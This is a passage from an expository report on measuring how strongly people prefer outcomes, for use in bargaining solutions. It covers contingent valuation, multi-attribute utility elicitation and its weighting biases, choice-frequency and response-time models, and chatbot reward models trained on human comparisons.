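Horowitz and McConnell make the same point about property rights. They suggest that, with a ratio of about seven, roughly seven times as much land would escape development if the public held the development rights as if it had to buy them from landowners. Whoever decides what happens without an agreement therefore has a large influence on the result before anyone calculates a solution.

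People may also feel that they own something they would lose without an agreement. Suppose Ana has used the system every morning for a year, but the licence will lapse unless she and Ben renew it together, so her disagreement outcome is having no system. If the interviewer asks how much money she would accept to give up her mornings with the system, she will answer as an owner, and her answer may be several times too high. The interviewer should instead ask what she would pay for those mornings if the licence had already lapsed, though she may find that hard to imagine.

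Researchers mostly ask for WTP, which is the easier question, even where people already have a right to the good and WTA would be more appropriate. *Revisiting the Gap Between the Willingness-to-Pay and Willingness-to-Accept for Public Goods* attributes this practice to doubts about the gap.

### When there is nothing to buy

An interviewer can't sell Ana a clean coastline the way they can sell her an hour of computing time. In a *contingent valuation* survey, the interviewer instead describes a programme that would provide a public good and asks people what they would pay for it. Their answers can include the value they place on things they will never use or visit, which their purchases don't reveal.

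The method became controversial after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. The state commissioned a survey in which Richard Carson and colleagues asked households across the United States whether they would pay for a programme to prevent another such spill. The median household would pay $31, or about $2.8 billion for the whole country. Exxon settled the state and federal governments' claims in 1991 for about $1 billion and sponsored research by economists who doubted the method.

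In one of those studies, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save migrating birds from ponds of waste oil. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Critics call this *insensitivity to scope* and argue that people were stating what they would give to feel they had helped, rather than what the birds were worth to them. Defenders of such surveys reply that the researchers questioned people in shopping malls, and that all three numbers may have sounded small because people were told that even the largest was only about 2% of the birds.

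Answers like these could distort a bargain. Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing a budget. Ana wants to spend it on saving birds, and Ben wants to spend it on a project for which he values every dollar equally. The number of birds saved is proportional to the money spent on them. If Ana's WTP rises from $80 to $88 when the number of birds becomes 100 times as large, a power curve through those two answers has an exponent of 0.02. The Nash solution would then give 2% of the budget to the birds. That might be reasonable if Ana really cares almost as much about saving a few birds as about saving many. If she simply didn't take in the numbers, the 2% would reflect her inattention rather than her preferences.

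In 1993, a panel chaired by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow advised the US government on whether to use such surveys in damage claims. It concluded that the surveys could give courts a starting point if they met strict conditions. Interviewers should question people in person, remind them of their budgets and of substitutes for the good, and then ask for a yes-or-no vote on a programme with a stated cost. Researchers should also show that answers change with the programme's scope. The panel recommended asking for WTP even where WTA was the right measure in theory, because WTP gives lower and therefore more cautious figures.

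The panel didn't end the dispute. According to the OECD, a 1994 critique by Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman focused on insensitivity to scope. In 2012, Hausman called the method "hopeless" and claimed that respondents "invent their answers on the fly". He also objected to the WTP–WTA gap and to *hypothetical bias*, the tendency of people to state higher values when they don't have to pay. Carson replied that year that well-designed surveys do respond to scope and that ignoring goods without prices amounts to valuing them at zero.

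Other evidence gives Carson some support. *Contingent Valuation and Revealed Preference Methodologies* (1995), a draft that lists Carson as its contact, compares survey values with estimates from people's behaviour, such as what they paid to travel to a park. In 616 comparisons from 83 studies, the survey values averaged 89% of the estimates from behaviour, and the median was 75%. So the surveys didn't generally exaggerate. But this comparison is only possible for goods that affect behaviour. It can't be made for the value people place on a coast they will never visit, which was the main issue after the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

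The largest later test followed BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Richard Bishop and colleagues, who published the results in 2017, told some households about a smaller set of injuries from the spill and others about a larger set, which added harm to dolphins, deep-water corals and other animals. They then asked both groups to vote on a programme to prevent a similar spill. Households would pay an average of $136 to prevent the smaller set and $153 to prevent the larger one, for which the total was $17.2 billion. As expected, they would pay more to prevent more harm, but economic theory doesn't determine whether 12.5% more is enough for the added harm.

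The yes-or-no vote recommended by the panel makes the results hard to use for bargaining between individuals, because each respondent usually votes on only one price. If Ana votes yes at $50, we know that her WTP is at least $50, but not whether it is $51 or $500. Researchers can estimate a group's average WTP from how the share of yes votes falls as the price rises. This estimate depends heavily on what they assume about people who would pay more than the highest price in the survey. A bargaining solution could use such averages if the parties were groups, such as coastal and inland households. But averaging dollars from rich and poor members would still give the rich more weight within each group.

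## How have planners elicited the values of several stakeholders in public decisions?

People disagree about how to weigh cost against noise, safety or wildlife, so planners who choose an airport site or regulate a lake often need to know how much each of these matters to each stakeholder. A yes-or-no vote on a whole programme doesn't show this. In *multi-attribute utility theory*, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in a 1976 textbook, an interviewer asks about each attribute separately and combines the answers into one utility for each option. Planners have used it and simpler related methods to question many stakeholders, but they have seldom wanted a formula to pick the compromise.

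### Building a utility from its parts

For each attribute i, the interviewer finds a utility curve uᵢ that runs from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best, and a weight kᵢ. In the *additive form*, the weights sum to 1 and the utility of an option is

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ.

The *multiplicative form* has one more constant, k:

1 + k·u = (1 + k·k₁u₁) × (1 + k·k₂u₂) × … × (1 + k·kₙuₙ).

The weights determine k, because u must be 1 when every attribute is at its best. If the weights sum to more than 1, k is negative, and a good level on one attribute makes the others matter less. If they sum to less than 1, k is positive, and a good level on one attribute makes the others matter more.

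Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, gives conditions under which one of these two forms must hold when there are at least three attributes:

- Preferential independence: how a person trades one attribute against another doesn't depend on the levels of the rest. If Ana would pay $50 more a month for a faster system, she would pay it however long the provider keeps her files.
- Utility independence: a person's choices among gambles on one attribute don't depend on the levels of the others.

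A multiplicative utility function is justified if one attribute is utility independent of the rest and every pair that includes it is preferentially independent of the others. The additive form also requires that preferences depend only on the odds of each attribute's levels, not on which levels occur together. For example, if all else is equal, Ana must be indifferent between a coin toss that gives her either a fast system with good privacy or a slow one with poor privacy, and a coin toss that gives her either a fast system with poor privacy or a slow one with good privacy.

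These conditions can fail. For example, if storage is useless to Ana without daytime hours, her choices among gambles on storage depend on whether she has those hours, and neither form fits exactly. But when the conditions roughly hold, the interviewer needs only one curve and one weight per attribute, and never has to ask about trade-offs among more than two attributes at once.

### A session with two stakeholders

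Suppose Ana and Ben must agree on a contract for their shared AI system. If they don't, an old contract continues. They first list what matters to them: each person's monthly cost, the waiting time per task, and how long the provider keeps their files. The interviewer then sets ranges of $100 to $300, 2 to 10 minutes, and 0 to 30 days, which cover all the options and the old contract.

The next step is to find each person's single-attribute curves, using gambles like those described earlier. Ana finds a four-minute wait as good as an 80% chance of two minutes and a 20% chance of ten, so the four-minute wait has a utility of 0.8 for her. Her other curves and all of Ben's are straight lines.

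The interviewer can find the weights by *swing weighting*. Ana imagines a contract with every attribute at its worst level and says which one she would most like to move to its best level. She picks waiting time, which gets 100 points. She then gives 60 points to moving the time the provider keeps files from worst to best, and 40 to doing the same for cost. Dividing each score by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Ben gives 100 points to cost, 15 to waiting time and 10 to files, so his weights are 0.8, 0.12 and 0.08.

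| Contract | Monthly cost | Wait | Days provider keeps files | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | $300 | 2 min | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Standard | $180 | 4 min | 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Basic | $100 | 10 min | 30 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Old contract | $250 | 10 min | 30 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

For example, Ana's utility for the standard contract is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.67. With the old contract as the disagreement point, the Nash solution is the standard contract, where the product of gains is 0.62 × 0.41 = 0.254. No lottery gives a higher product. The KS solution is a lottery with an 85% chance of the standard contract and a 15% chance of the basic one, which gives each person 73% of their largest possible gain.

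The interviewer still has to check the answers against each other. Ben's weights imply that he would pay $30 more a month to cut the wait from ten minutes to two. If he says $60 when asked directly, he needs to revise one of his answers. The interviewer can also compare the finished utilities with new choices. Keeney describes a study in which Douwe Yntema and Laura Klem modelled how 20 US Air Force pilots judged the safety of landings, then asked each pilot to choose one situation from each of 40 pairs. Yntema and Klem found the match between the models and the pilots' choices satisfactory.

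Swing weights come from judgments without risk, so they measure strength of preference. To get vNM utilities, the interviewer can describe a gamble that puts all three attributes at either their best or their worst. The interviewer then asks Ana what chance of the best outcome would make the gamble as good as having waiting time at its best and the other two attributes at their worst. If the additive form holds, she should answer 50%, and her answers for the three attributes should sum to 100%. If she instead says 60% for waiting, 40% for files and 30% for cost, the multiplicative form applies with k = −0.60, her utility for the standard contract rises to 0.73, and the KS solution gives the basic contract a 19% chance. But these questions are standard gambles, which bias answers upward, so a total above 100% may come from that bias and not from how the attributes interact.

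### Whose values did planners elicit?

In 1971, Mexico's Ministry of Public Works had to recommend how to develop Mexico City's airports for the rest of the century. Keeney, Raiffa and Richard de Neufville helped the ministry compare strategies on cost, capacity, safety, noise, access time and disruption to communities. They elicited a utility function over these six attributes from Mexico's Director of Airports. A later model added political effects, prestige and the flexibility to change course. According to Keeney, the work greatly influenced the ministry's recommendations, but its effect on the final decision is unclear.

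The study shows that an official can put numbers on very different objectives, but it did not measure disagreement between people. Residents near a runway affected the result only through the weight the director gave to noise and disruption, so the study produced no separate utilities for a bargaining calculation.

Keeney reports that Jacques Gros studied nuclear power stations on the New England coast and obtained separate utility functions for environmentalists, electricity companies, regulators and local groups. All four functions covered cost, population within 15 miles, the temperature of the released cooling water, and the number of reactors on the site. If Gros had also measured what each group expected without an agreement, an analyst could have calculated a Nash solution. However, the answers came from individuals who knew the groups' interests, and such people may misjudge how much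 a group would give up.

In West Germany, the federal research ministry wanted to know whether any energy policy could win broad support despite the conflict over nuclear power. *Decision Analytic Tools for Resolving Uncertainty in the Energy Debate* (Renn, 1986) describes how researchers at the Jülich nuclear research centre invited ten organizations to take part. A federation of citizens' environmental groups declined. The other nine included a power-plant manufacturer, the labour unions, the Catholic and Protestant churches and a nature protection society. Interviewers asked their representatives what mattered to them about energy systems and arranged the answers in a *value tree*, with general values at the top and specific criteria below. Each organization had to approve its own tree.

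The researchers then merged the nine trees into one. *Structuring West Germany's energy objectives* (1987), which Renn wrote with Keeney and Detlof von Winterfeldt, presents the combined tree as an aid to communication and constructive compromise. Renn (1986) explains in *Decision Making in Energy Policies with Conflicting Interests* that the tree had more than 100 items, and that the organizations could all accept it because each was free to give any item a weight of zero. They had agreed only on a list of topics, so none of them had to make concessions. One policymaker who received the list complained that "too much is too much".

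Randomly chosen citizens, not the organizations, supplied the weights after spending four days learning about four energy scenarios and their effects. Most favoured moderate scenarios that gave high priority to saving energy and used nuclear power only for demand that other sources couldn't meet. The researchers reported the results to policymakers as a basis for discussion. A bargaining solution between, say, the unions and the nature protection society would have needed each organization's own weights.

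A more recent study, *Using Value-Focused Thinking and Multicriteria Decision Making to Evaluate Energy Transition Alternatives*, did use multi-attribute utilities to represent stakeholders' preferences. Professional stakeholders and energy experts developed a common set of objectives and evaluated four paths for Germany's energy system until 2030.

Finnish and Swiss planners have more often questioned stakeholders directly. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) reviews 61 environmental and energy cases, including six from Finland and eight from Switzerland. In a Finnish study of flood protection, Marttunen and Raimo Hämäläinen sorted respondents into supporters, opponents and neutrals by their attitudes before the analysis. To plan Swiss water supplies, Lisa Scholten and colleagues used an online survey to introduce stakeholders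 to the problem and drop irrelevant objectives, then interviewed them face to face. In a wastewater case, Judit Lienert and colleagues collected weights from up to 314 people. They concluded that choosing a cheaper wastewater system over a good one would save too little money to justify the environmental harm.

### Why the numbers rarely reached a bargaining formula

Nobody appears to have computed a Nash or KS compromise from the answers in any of these cases. Marttunen and colleagues found that some analysts averaged people's results and others weighted people by their power in the decision. Many analysts wanted to help people explore a problem and talk to each other, not to calculate a choice.

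Renn rejected formulas for combining groups' values on principle. He argued that attempts to construct a utility function for society are either too abstract to use or open to strategic manoeuvres. He thought game theory might describe how groups in conflict behave, but couldn't determine what policymakers should decide when both facts and values are in dispute. Nash's rule answers part of this objection because it doesn't need a common unit of utility. But it would still reward an organization for misreporting its weights, and it assumes that the parties agree on what each option would do, which they didn't in the German dispute.

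Much of the published data couldn't be used to compute bargaining outcomes. Of the 61 cases, 30 report only one set of weights, and 20 report only averages over all participants. In 24 cases, the analysts used methods that measure value without risk. In another 20, they used the *analytic hierarchy process*, in which people compare objectives in pairs, usually without seeing the ranges of possible outcomes. Marttunen and colleagues point out that the meaning of these weights is less clear. Planners also tend to scale each attribute from the worst to the best of the available options, and the outcome without an agreement may lie outside that range.

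### Weights that ignore the ranges

An attribute's weight is meaningful only relative to the range between its worst and best levels. If the cheapest contract costs $100 and the most expensive costs $500 instead of $300, moving from the worst cost to the best saves Ben twice as much, so the weight of cost relative to his other weights should double. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found that people adjust their weights by less than this.

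They measured the adjustment with an index that is 1 if people adjust fully and 0 if they don't adjust at all. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reports that their results ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with an average of 0.34. The index depends heavily on how people are asked. In Gregory Fischer's 1995 experiments, it was 0.12 when people rated how important each attribute was, 0.62 with swing weights, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when people stated how much of one attribute they would give up for another.

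The bias could change Ana and Ben's compromise. Suppose the interviewer sets the cost range at $100 to $500, although no contract costs more than $300. Ben should now give 200 points to cost for every 15 he gives to waiting and 10 to files. If he makes only a third of the required change, he gives cost 133. The chance that the lottery in the KS solution picks the basic contract then falls from 15% to 4%. If he doesn't adjust at all, the lottery no longer includes the basic contract and has a 10% chance of picking the premium one, which is no better for him than the old contract. The Nash solution remains the standard contract in both cases.

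Something similar seems to have happened in real projects. Marttunen and colleagues cite a study of wind farms in which one stakeholder weighted a small difference in public acceptance (4.5 to 5.5 on a ten-point scale) seven times as heavily as a €117 million difference in investment costs. In another case, people rated the importance of objectives directly, and two stakeholders were surprised when the most expensive option ranked first.

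Monat proposes changing the scales instead of the weights. In his example, a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 compares three cars that cost between $15,900 and $16,100. If the cheapest car scores 10 for price and the most expensive scores 0, the cheapest wins despite being worse in every other respect, with 7 points out of 10 against 3 for the most expensive. Monat would have the buyer choose the ends of each scale from experience or imagination, so that a $200 difference hardly affects the score. People could then keep their general sense of what is important. But the scales would have to be right, and von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on people's intuitive ranges were no better than weights for stated ranges.

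### Weights that depend on the layout

If an interviewer replaces "privacy" with "how long the provider keeps files" and "who can read them", the two new attributes will probably get more weight together than privacy got alone, even though the contracts haven't changed. Marttunen and colleagues found this *splitting bias* in all the experiments they reviewed that tested for it. Whoever draws the value tree can therefore change the bargaining outcome without changing anyone's preferences.

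The opposite can happen when people weight the main branches of a tree first and then divide each branch's weight among its parts. If one branch has two objectives and another has five, and all seven are equally important, the larger branch should get 2.5 times the weight of the smaller one. People don't seem to adjust enough for the number of objectives in each branch. Marttunen and colleagues compared the smallest and largest branches in 103 sets of weights from real cases. In 71% of them, objectives in the smallest branch had a higher average weight than those in the largest. In 32%, the average weights differed by roughly the ratio of the branch sizes, as they would if people gave both branches about the same total.

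These figures don't prove that the weights were wrong, because a branch with few objectives may contain the ones people care about most. The real cases also provided no evidence of another suspected bias, a tendency to weight everything equally, since the lowest weight of a main objective averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43. Environmental objectives got an average weight of 0.38 and economic ones 0.22, possibly because few participants would have had to pay for the projects.

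Training people to avoid splitting bias has had limited success. In *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008) tested instruction and training in a real case, the regulation of a Finnish lake and river system. Local residents and university students weighted the same issues using differently structured value trees. According to Marttunen and colleagues, splitting bias appeared even among people who had been told to avoid it. They also report that some students treated the task as an exercise in calculating how to minimize the bias, so these students might have given consistent weights without thinking more carefully about the lake.

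Swiss researchers tried hiding the detailed objectives until people had weighted the main ones. This keeps people from giving a main objective extra weight because it has a long list of detailed objectives under it, but they must judge a broad label such as "environment" without seeing what it includes. Weighting the detailed objectives first makes the ranges easier to understand. An interviewer could use both orders and ask the person to resolve any differences.

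### WeBuildAI

In 2019, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue on WeBuildAI, which used stakeholders' own models to help design an algorithm. Volunteers at the Pittsburgh charity take surplus food from donors to organizations that distribute it. The algorithm had to recommend a recipient for each donation, weighing short journeys against need.

Donors, volunteers, recipient organizations and the charity's staff chose between pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as travel time, local poverty and how recently they had received a donation. A program used these choices to estimate how much weight each person gave to each feature. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, and then chose whether the estimated model or their own rules represented them better. They also decided how much influence each group should have.

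The program inferred weights from choices between whole options, so nobody had to rate "poverty" or "distance" in the abstract. Von Nitzsch and Weber had found less range bias with a statistical procedure of this general kind than with direct ratings.

For each donation, every participant's model ranked the possible recipients. The algorithm then combined the rankings with the *Borda rule*, which gives an option more points the higher each model ranks it. Lee and colleagues reported that participants felt their models represented their beliefs, and that the algorithm distributed donations more fairly.

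The Borda rule does not require putting people's utilities on a common scale, but it ignores how strongly each person prefers one option to another. For Ana and Ben's three contracts, it gives a three-way tie, because Ana ranks them premium, standard, basic and Ben ranks them in reverse. Both bargaining solutions favour the standard contract, which gives each of them most of what they want. To use the Nash solution for food donations, Lee and colleagues would also have needed each person's utility for the outcome if no agreement were reached, such as the food going to waste.

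## Can strength of preference be read from how often and how fast people choose?

WeBuildAI's Borda rule ignored strength of preference, but the choices people made between recipients may have contained some information about it. Someone who only slightly prefers one recipient will sometimes pick the other when the same pair comes up again, and may hesitate each time. Researchers use both the frequency and the speed of choices to estimate how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another, without asking them to state odds, prices or weights.

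### From frequencies to utilities

A *random utility model* assumes that a person's utility for an outcome has a fixed part u and a random part, which may come from mood, inattention or mistakes. The person picks whichever outcome has the higher total at that moment. In the *Bradley–Terry–Luce (BTL) model*, the chance of choosing A over B follows a logistic curve:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(uA − uB)/s)),

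where s is the size of the noise. Solving for the utility difference gives

(uA − uB)/s = ln(P / (1 − P)).

If Ana picks A 73% of the time, the utility difference between A and the alternative is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1 unit of her own noise. If she picks it 88% of the time, the difference is about 2 units. A precise estimate takes many answers. With ten repetitions and a true frequency of 73%, an observed frequency one standard deviation too low gives a difference of 0.4, and one standard deviation too high gives 1.9.

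An analyst can't separate the difference uA − uB from the noise s using choice frequencies alone. Suppose Ana and Ben both prefer A to B by 2 units. Ana answers carefully, with s = 1, and picks A 88% of the time. Ben answers carelessly, with s = 2, and picks A 73% of the time. An analyst who assumes the same noise for both will conclude that Ana cares twice as much, and a rule that adds up utilities will then give her preferences twice the weight of Ben's.

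The Nash and KS solutions avoid this problem because they don't depend on the unit used for each person's utility. But this works only if Ben's noise is the same for every question and the logistic curve correctly describes his choices.

### When the noise doesn't cancel

People almost never pick an option that is plainly worse, however small the difference. In the earlier three-contract example, the old contract is identical to the basic one except that it costs $150 more a month. Ana cares little about cost, so the gap is only 0.15 on her utility scale. If her noise is 0.13 for most questions, she picks premium over standard 73% of the time and standard over basic 97% of the time.

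With the same noise, Ana would pick the basic contract over the old one 76% of the time. But she can see that she would be paying more for the same service under the old contract, so suppose she picks the basic one 99% of the time. The BTL model then estimates the utility gap between the two at 0.60 instead of 0.15. Because the old contract is the disagreement point, this adds 0.45 to her estimated gain from every new contract. The chance of the basic contract in the KS lottery rises from 15% to 29%, and even the Nash solution changes, from the standard contract to a lottery with a 6% chance of the basic one. Ana does worse under both rules because one of her questions was easy. An interviewer could reduce this error by asking her to compare the old contract with one that is cheaper but slower, so that she has to weigh price against speed.

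The estimated utilities also depend on the shape of the curve. The *probit model*, unlike the BTL model, assumes normally distributed noise. From Ana's other two frequencies, the gap between standard and basic is 3.6 times the gap between premium and standard under the BTL model, and 3.2 times under the probit model. Her answers are unlikely to show which model is right. If she picks A over B and B over C 73% of the time each, the BTL model predicts that she will pick A over C 88% of the time, and the probit model predicts 89%. She would have to choose between A and C about 4,000 times before the analyst could tell which model fits better.

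### Do people repeat their moral choices?

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In their larger study, they analysed answers from 52 participants over up to ten sessions in two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, in shuffled order. Participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time for the three easy pairs and 86% to 88% of the time for the three controversial ones. All but five participants changed at least one answer.

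The BTL model fits part of this pattern. Boerstler and colleagues used it to estimate how much weight each participant gave to features such as years of life gained and time on the waiting list. On the controversial pairs, participants were more consistent when the fitted difference between the patients was larger (a rank correlation of 0.54).

But the fitted weights were unstable. When Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate logistic model to each session, two models of the same person agreed on 83% of all possible pairs on average. Models of different people, fitted to all of their sessions, agreed on 78%. Limited data explains much of the disagreement between models of the same person, because models fitted to the answers of a perfectly consistent rule still agreed on only 89%. Even so, if a bargaining solution used one session per person, a change from one day to the next could easily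 look like a conflict between people.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 404 people over three to five sessions. Participants changed their answers to the same pair about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Models trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group of participants than for the most stable group. For the least stable group, the error rate generally rose as more questions followed the training data.

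Some participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been tired or worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow a considered change of mind but not fatigue, and that choices alone don't show which one occurred. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), four participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant while explaining their reasoning.

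The BTL model can give badly wrong estimates when someone changes their mind. Suppose Ana firmly prefers A in the first seven of ten sessions, then reconsiders and firmly prefers B in the last three. She chooses A 70% of the time, so fitting the model to all ten sessions gives a weak preference for A, which she never had.

### Why close choices take longer

Participants in Boerstler and colleagues' study were slower when they departed from their usual answer, taking 13.7 seconds on average for one controversial pair, compared with 9.1 seconds otherwise. Psychologists explain such differences with the *drift-diffusion model*, in which a person choosing between outcomes A and B keeps a running total of noisy evidence for and against A. The total starts at zero and drifts towards the better outcome at a speed μ, which is proportional to the utility difference. The person chooses A if the total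 reaches an upper boundary b and B if it reaches −b. When the utility difference is large, the total quickly reaches the boundary for the better outcome. When it is small, the total takes longer to reach a boundary and more often reaches the wrong one.

If the random movement has a variance of 1 per second, then

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2μb)), and the average time is (b/μ) · tanh(μb).

The formula for P is the BTL model with 2μb in place of the utility difference divided by the noise. A person who waits for more evidence has a larger b, and so appears to have a stronger preference. With μ = 0.5 and b = 2, Ana picks A 88% of the time and takes 3.0 seconds on average. If she is less careful with another question, so that b = 1, she picks the better outcome 73% of the time and takes 0.9 seconds. An analyst who has only the frequencies will infer that the utility difference in the first question is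 twice that in the second. An analyst who also has the response times can solve the two equations for μ and b, and find that μ = 0.5 for both questions.

This would remove an error that remains in a bargaining solution because Ana's care varies between questions. But the analyst has to subtract the time Ana spends reading and clicking, and the model has to describe how she decides.

### What response times can identify

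*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) makes a weaker assumption, requiring only that a larger utility difference at the moment of choice leads to a faster answer (the *chronometric relation*). It points out that, without assumptions about the noise, choice frequencies don't even reveal which outcome a person prefers on average.

In one example, a person repeatedly chooses between $1 for certain and a 5% chance of $20. The utility of x dollars is x^α, and each time they choose, α is equally likely to take any value from 0.4 to 1.4. The person takes the sure dollar whenever α is below 1, which is 60% of the time. Yet the gamble has the higher utility on average, by about 0.05, because the utility difference in its favour can reach about 2.31, while the difference in favour of the dollar is at most about 0.83.

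The example depends on giving $1 a utility of 1 in every mood. If $20 instead has a utility of 1 in every mood, the sure dollar has the higher average utility. Averaging one person's utilities over different moods therefore requires a common unit, just as adding different people's utilities does.

The main theorem gives a condition under which choices do reveal the preference. If, for every time limit, Ana picks A within the limit in at least as many trials as she picks B, then A's average utility for her is at least as high as B's. A choice of A within two seconds means that A's utility exceeded B's by more than some threshold at that moment, and the same threshold applies to choices of B. So if the condition holds for every time limit, large differences in favour of A are at least as common as equally large differences in favour of B, and the average can't favour B, whatever the shape of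 the noise. In the gamble example, the fastest choices would all be for the gamble, so the condition would fail for the dollar and the analyst would know not to rely on the 60%.

The theorem identifies the direction of a preference but not its size. If the noise is symmetric, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues can also rank the sizes of differences, using a percentile of the response times that depends on the choice frequency. For example, if Ana picks A 80% of the time, they use the 25th percentile (20/80) of her response times when she picks A. The shorter this time, the larger the difference.

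For Ana's contracts, such a ranking could show that the standard contract is closer to the premium one than to the basic one, so its utility must be more than halfway from basic to premium. The actual figure is 78%, but 55% would give the same ranking and a different KS solution. Comparisons with more contracts in between would narrow the range.

If Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also assume that the noise is the same for every pair, they can predict exact choice frequencies for pairs that nobody has been asked about. Converting those frequencies into utilities still requires a curve that relates the two.

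### Tests with people

Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, tested the chronometric relation in experiments on risk, waiting for money, and sharing money. In all of them, people took longest to choose when they valued the two options about equally.

In one experiment, 61 people first decided whether to accept a coin toss that would win them $12 or lose them $7.50. That choice alone could not distinguish the 44 who declined, but those who answered faster tended to be more averse to losses in the experiment as a whole (a rank correlation of 0.43).

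Konovalov and Krajbich also estimated preferences from response times without using the choices themselves. They assumed that each person was nearly indifferent in the slowest tenth of their answers. The resulting estimates had correlations between 0.44 and 0.71 with estimates from choices. *Measuring intertemporal preferences using response times*, which reports an earlier test with choices between money now and money later, found nearly identical discount rates with the two methods. Such estimates rely on an assumed formula for utility and use the times only to find its parameter, so they don't test whether the formula has the right shape.

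Slow choices were also less reliable. In a risk experiment where people answered each question twice, they took 2.36 seconds over choices they later reversed and 1.4 seconds over those they repeated. An interviewer could therefore use response times to decide which questions to ask again.

In *Happy Times*, Liu and Netzer (2023) looked for the same relation in an online survey of about 8,000 people. Participants first chose a broad answer, such as "rather happy", then refined it to "very happy" or "moderately happy". Those who chose the stronger version had given the broad answer faster. The difference was significant at the 1% level in 25 of 28 comparisons, which also covered questions about trust, politics and attitudes to risk.

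However, the effect was tiny compared with everything else that affects response times. In a regression in Liu and Netzer's online appendix, the strength of the answer explains only about 0.5% of the variation, a correlation of about 0.07. This can be enough to compare large groups, but we can tell almost nothing about how strongly Ana feels from the time she takes over one such question. In *Time is Knowledge*, Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) have since worked out more generally what can be learned about hidden quantities from response times. They use the result to test whether extra income adds less happiness as people get richer, which is a question about how a utility curve bends.

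Some other influences on response time are easier to correct for than others. If Ana reads slowly, she reads every question slowly. Liu and Netzer corrected for this by comparing each person's response times with the time they took to state their marital status. But a long question takes longer than a short one even if the preference is equally strong, and people speed up as they get used to a task. Konovalov and Krajbich left one of their experiments out of some analyses because its questions became harder as people got faster with practice. If an interviewer always asks about the disagreement outcome first, Ana's slow start could look like a weak preference for reaching an agreement.

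### Training reward models on response times

Companies that train chatbots usually ask about each pair of responses only once, so they can't observe how often a person would repeat a choice. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tries to get more information from each comparison by using how fast the person answered. It groups comparisons, for example by annotator, and ranks those in each group from fastest to slowest. It then trains a *reward model*, which scores the chatbot's responses, to give larger score differences to the comparisons that people answered faster.

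Suppose an annotator makes three comparisons, and the model's score differences in favour of the chosen responses are d₁, d₂ and d₃. The model treats the chance that the first comparison ranks highest as

e^(d₁) / (e^(d₁) + e^(d₂) + e^(d₃) + 1).

The 1 stands for an imaginary comparison with no difference, which always ranks last. Including this comparison pushes the model to score the chosen response above the rejected one. If a group has only one comparison, the formula reduces to the BTL model. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, a ranking of utility differences is enough to determine utilities, except for the choice of zero and unit. In practice, the ranking covers only the comparisons within each group and contains errors.

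With simulated response times, ResponseRank matched the accuracy of the BTL model with 61% to 83% of the data, and its score differences were closer to the true utility differences. The simulated annotators worked at different speeds, but their response times were related to their preferences by design.

Kaufmann and colleagues then used real response times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot responses. They grouped the comparisons by annotator and by text length, but the times still performed poorly. They suggest this was because annotators also had to rate the strength of their preferences and justify their choices, which lengthened the recorded times. A simpler task might give better results.

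Two methods from 2024, one by Shen Li and colleagues and one by Michael Shvartsman and colleagues, use models of the decision process such as drift-diffusion. Kaufmann and colleagues cite both as evidence that response times can improve predictions. They also point out that some methods of this kind need repeated questions or a fixed set of items, which ordinary chatbot training doesn't provide.

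The largest gain on MultiPref came from ranking comparisons by how far four annotators agreed. This raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 3 percentage points over the BTL model. But agreement measures how many annotators prefer a response, not how strongly each one prefers it. If all four slightly prefer the same response, the method treats that as a strong preference. Kaufmann and colleagues also tried using each annotator's own statement that a preference was "slight" or "clear", which is closer to what a bargaining solution needs. The gain was 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

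## What does a reward model trained on people's comparisons say about intensity?

ResponseRank, like most chatbot training, fits a single reward model to comparisons from many people, so the model's scores aren't any one person's utilities. If Ana and Ben compare the same responses and the company discards their names, the scores mix their answers and don't show how strongly either of them prefers anything. A bargaining solution needs separate utilities for each party, so whoever collects the comparisons has to record who made them.

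### What happens without the names

Training adjusts the scores to make people's answers as likely as possible under the BTL model. When there are two responses, the difference between their scores depends only on the share of answers that favour the first. If Ana picks the first response 90% of the time and Ben picks it 10% of the time, the share is 50%. Both responses then get the same score, as if Ana and Ben were indifferent.

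This is why pooling can't identify the compromise in the example from Zhong and colleagues, where everyone values response B at ½, while half of the population prefers A and the other half prefers C. The example is borderline, though, because if B were worth 0.6 to everyone, it would win 52% of the pooled comparisons against A and against C, and pooling would identify it. In the original example, a coin toss between A and C would give everyone the same expected utility as B, but Zhong and colleagues' method for learning rewards doesn't include lotteries.

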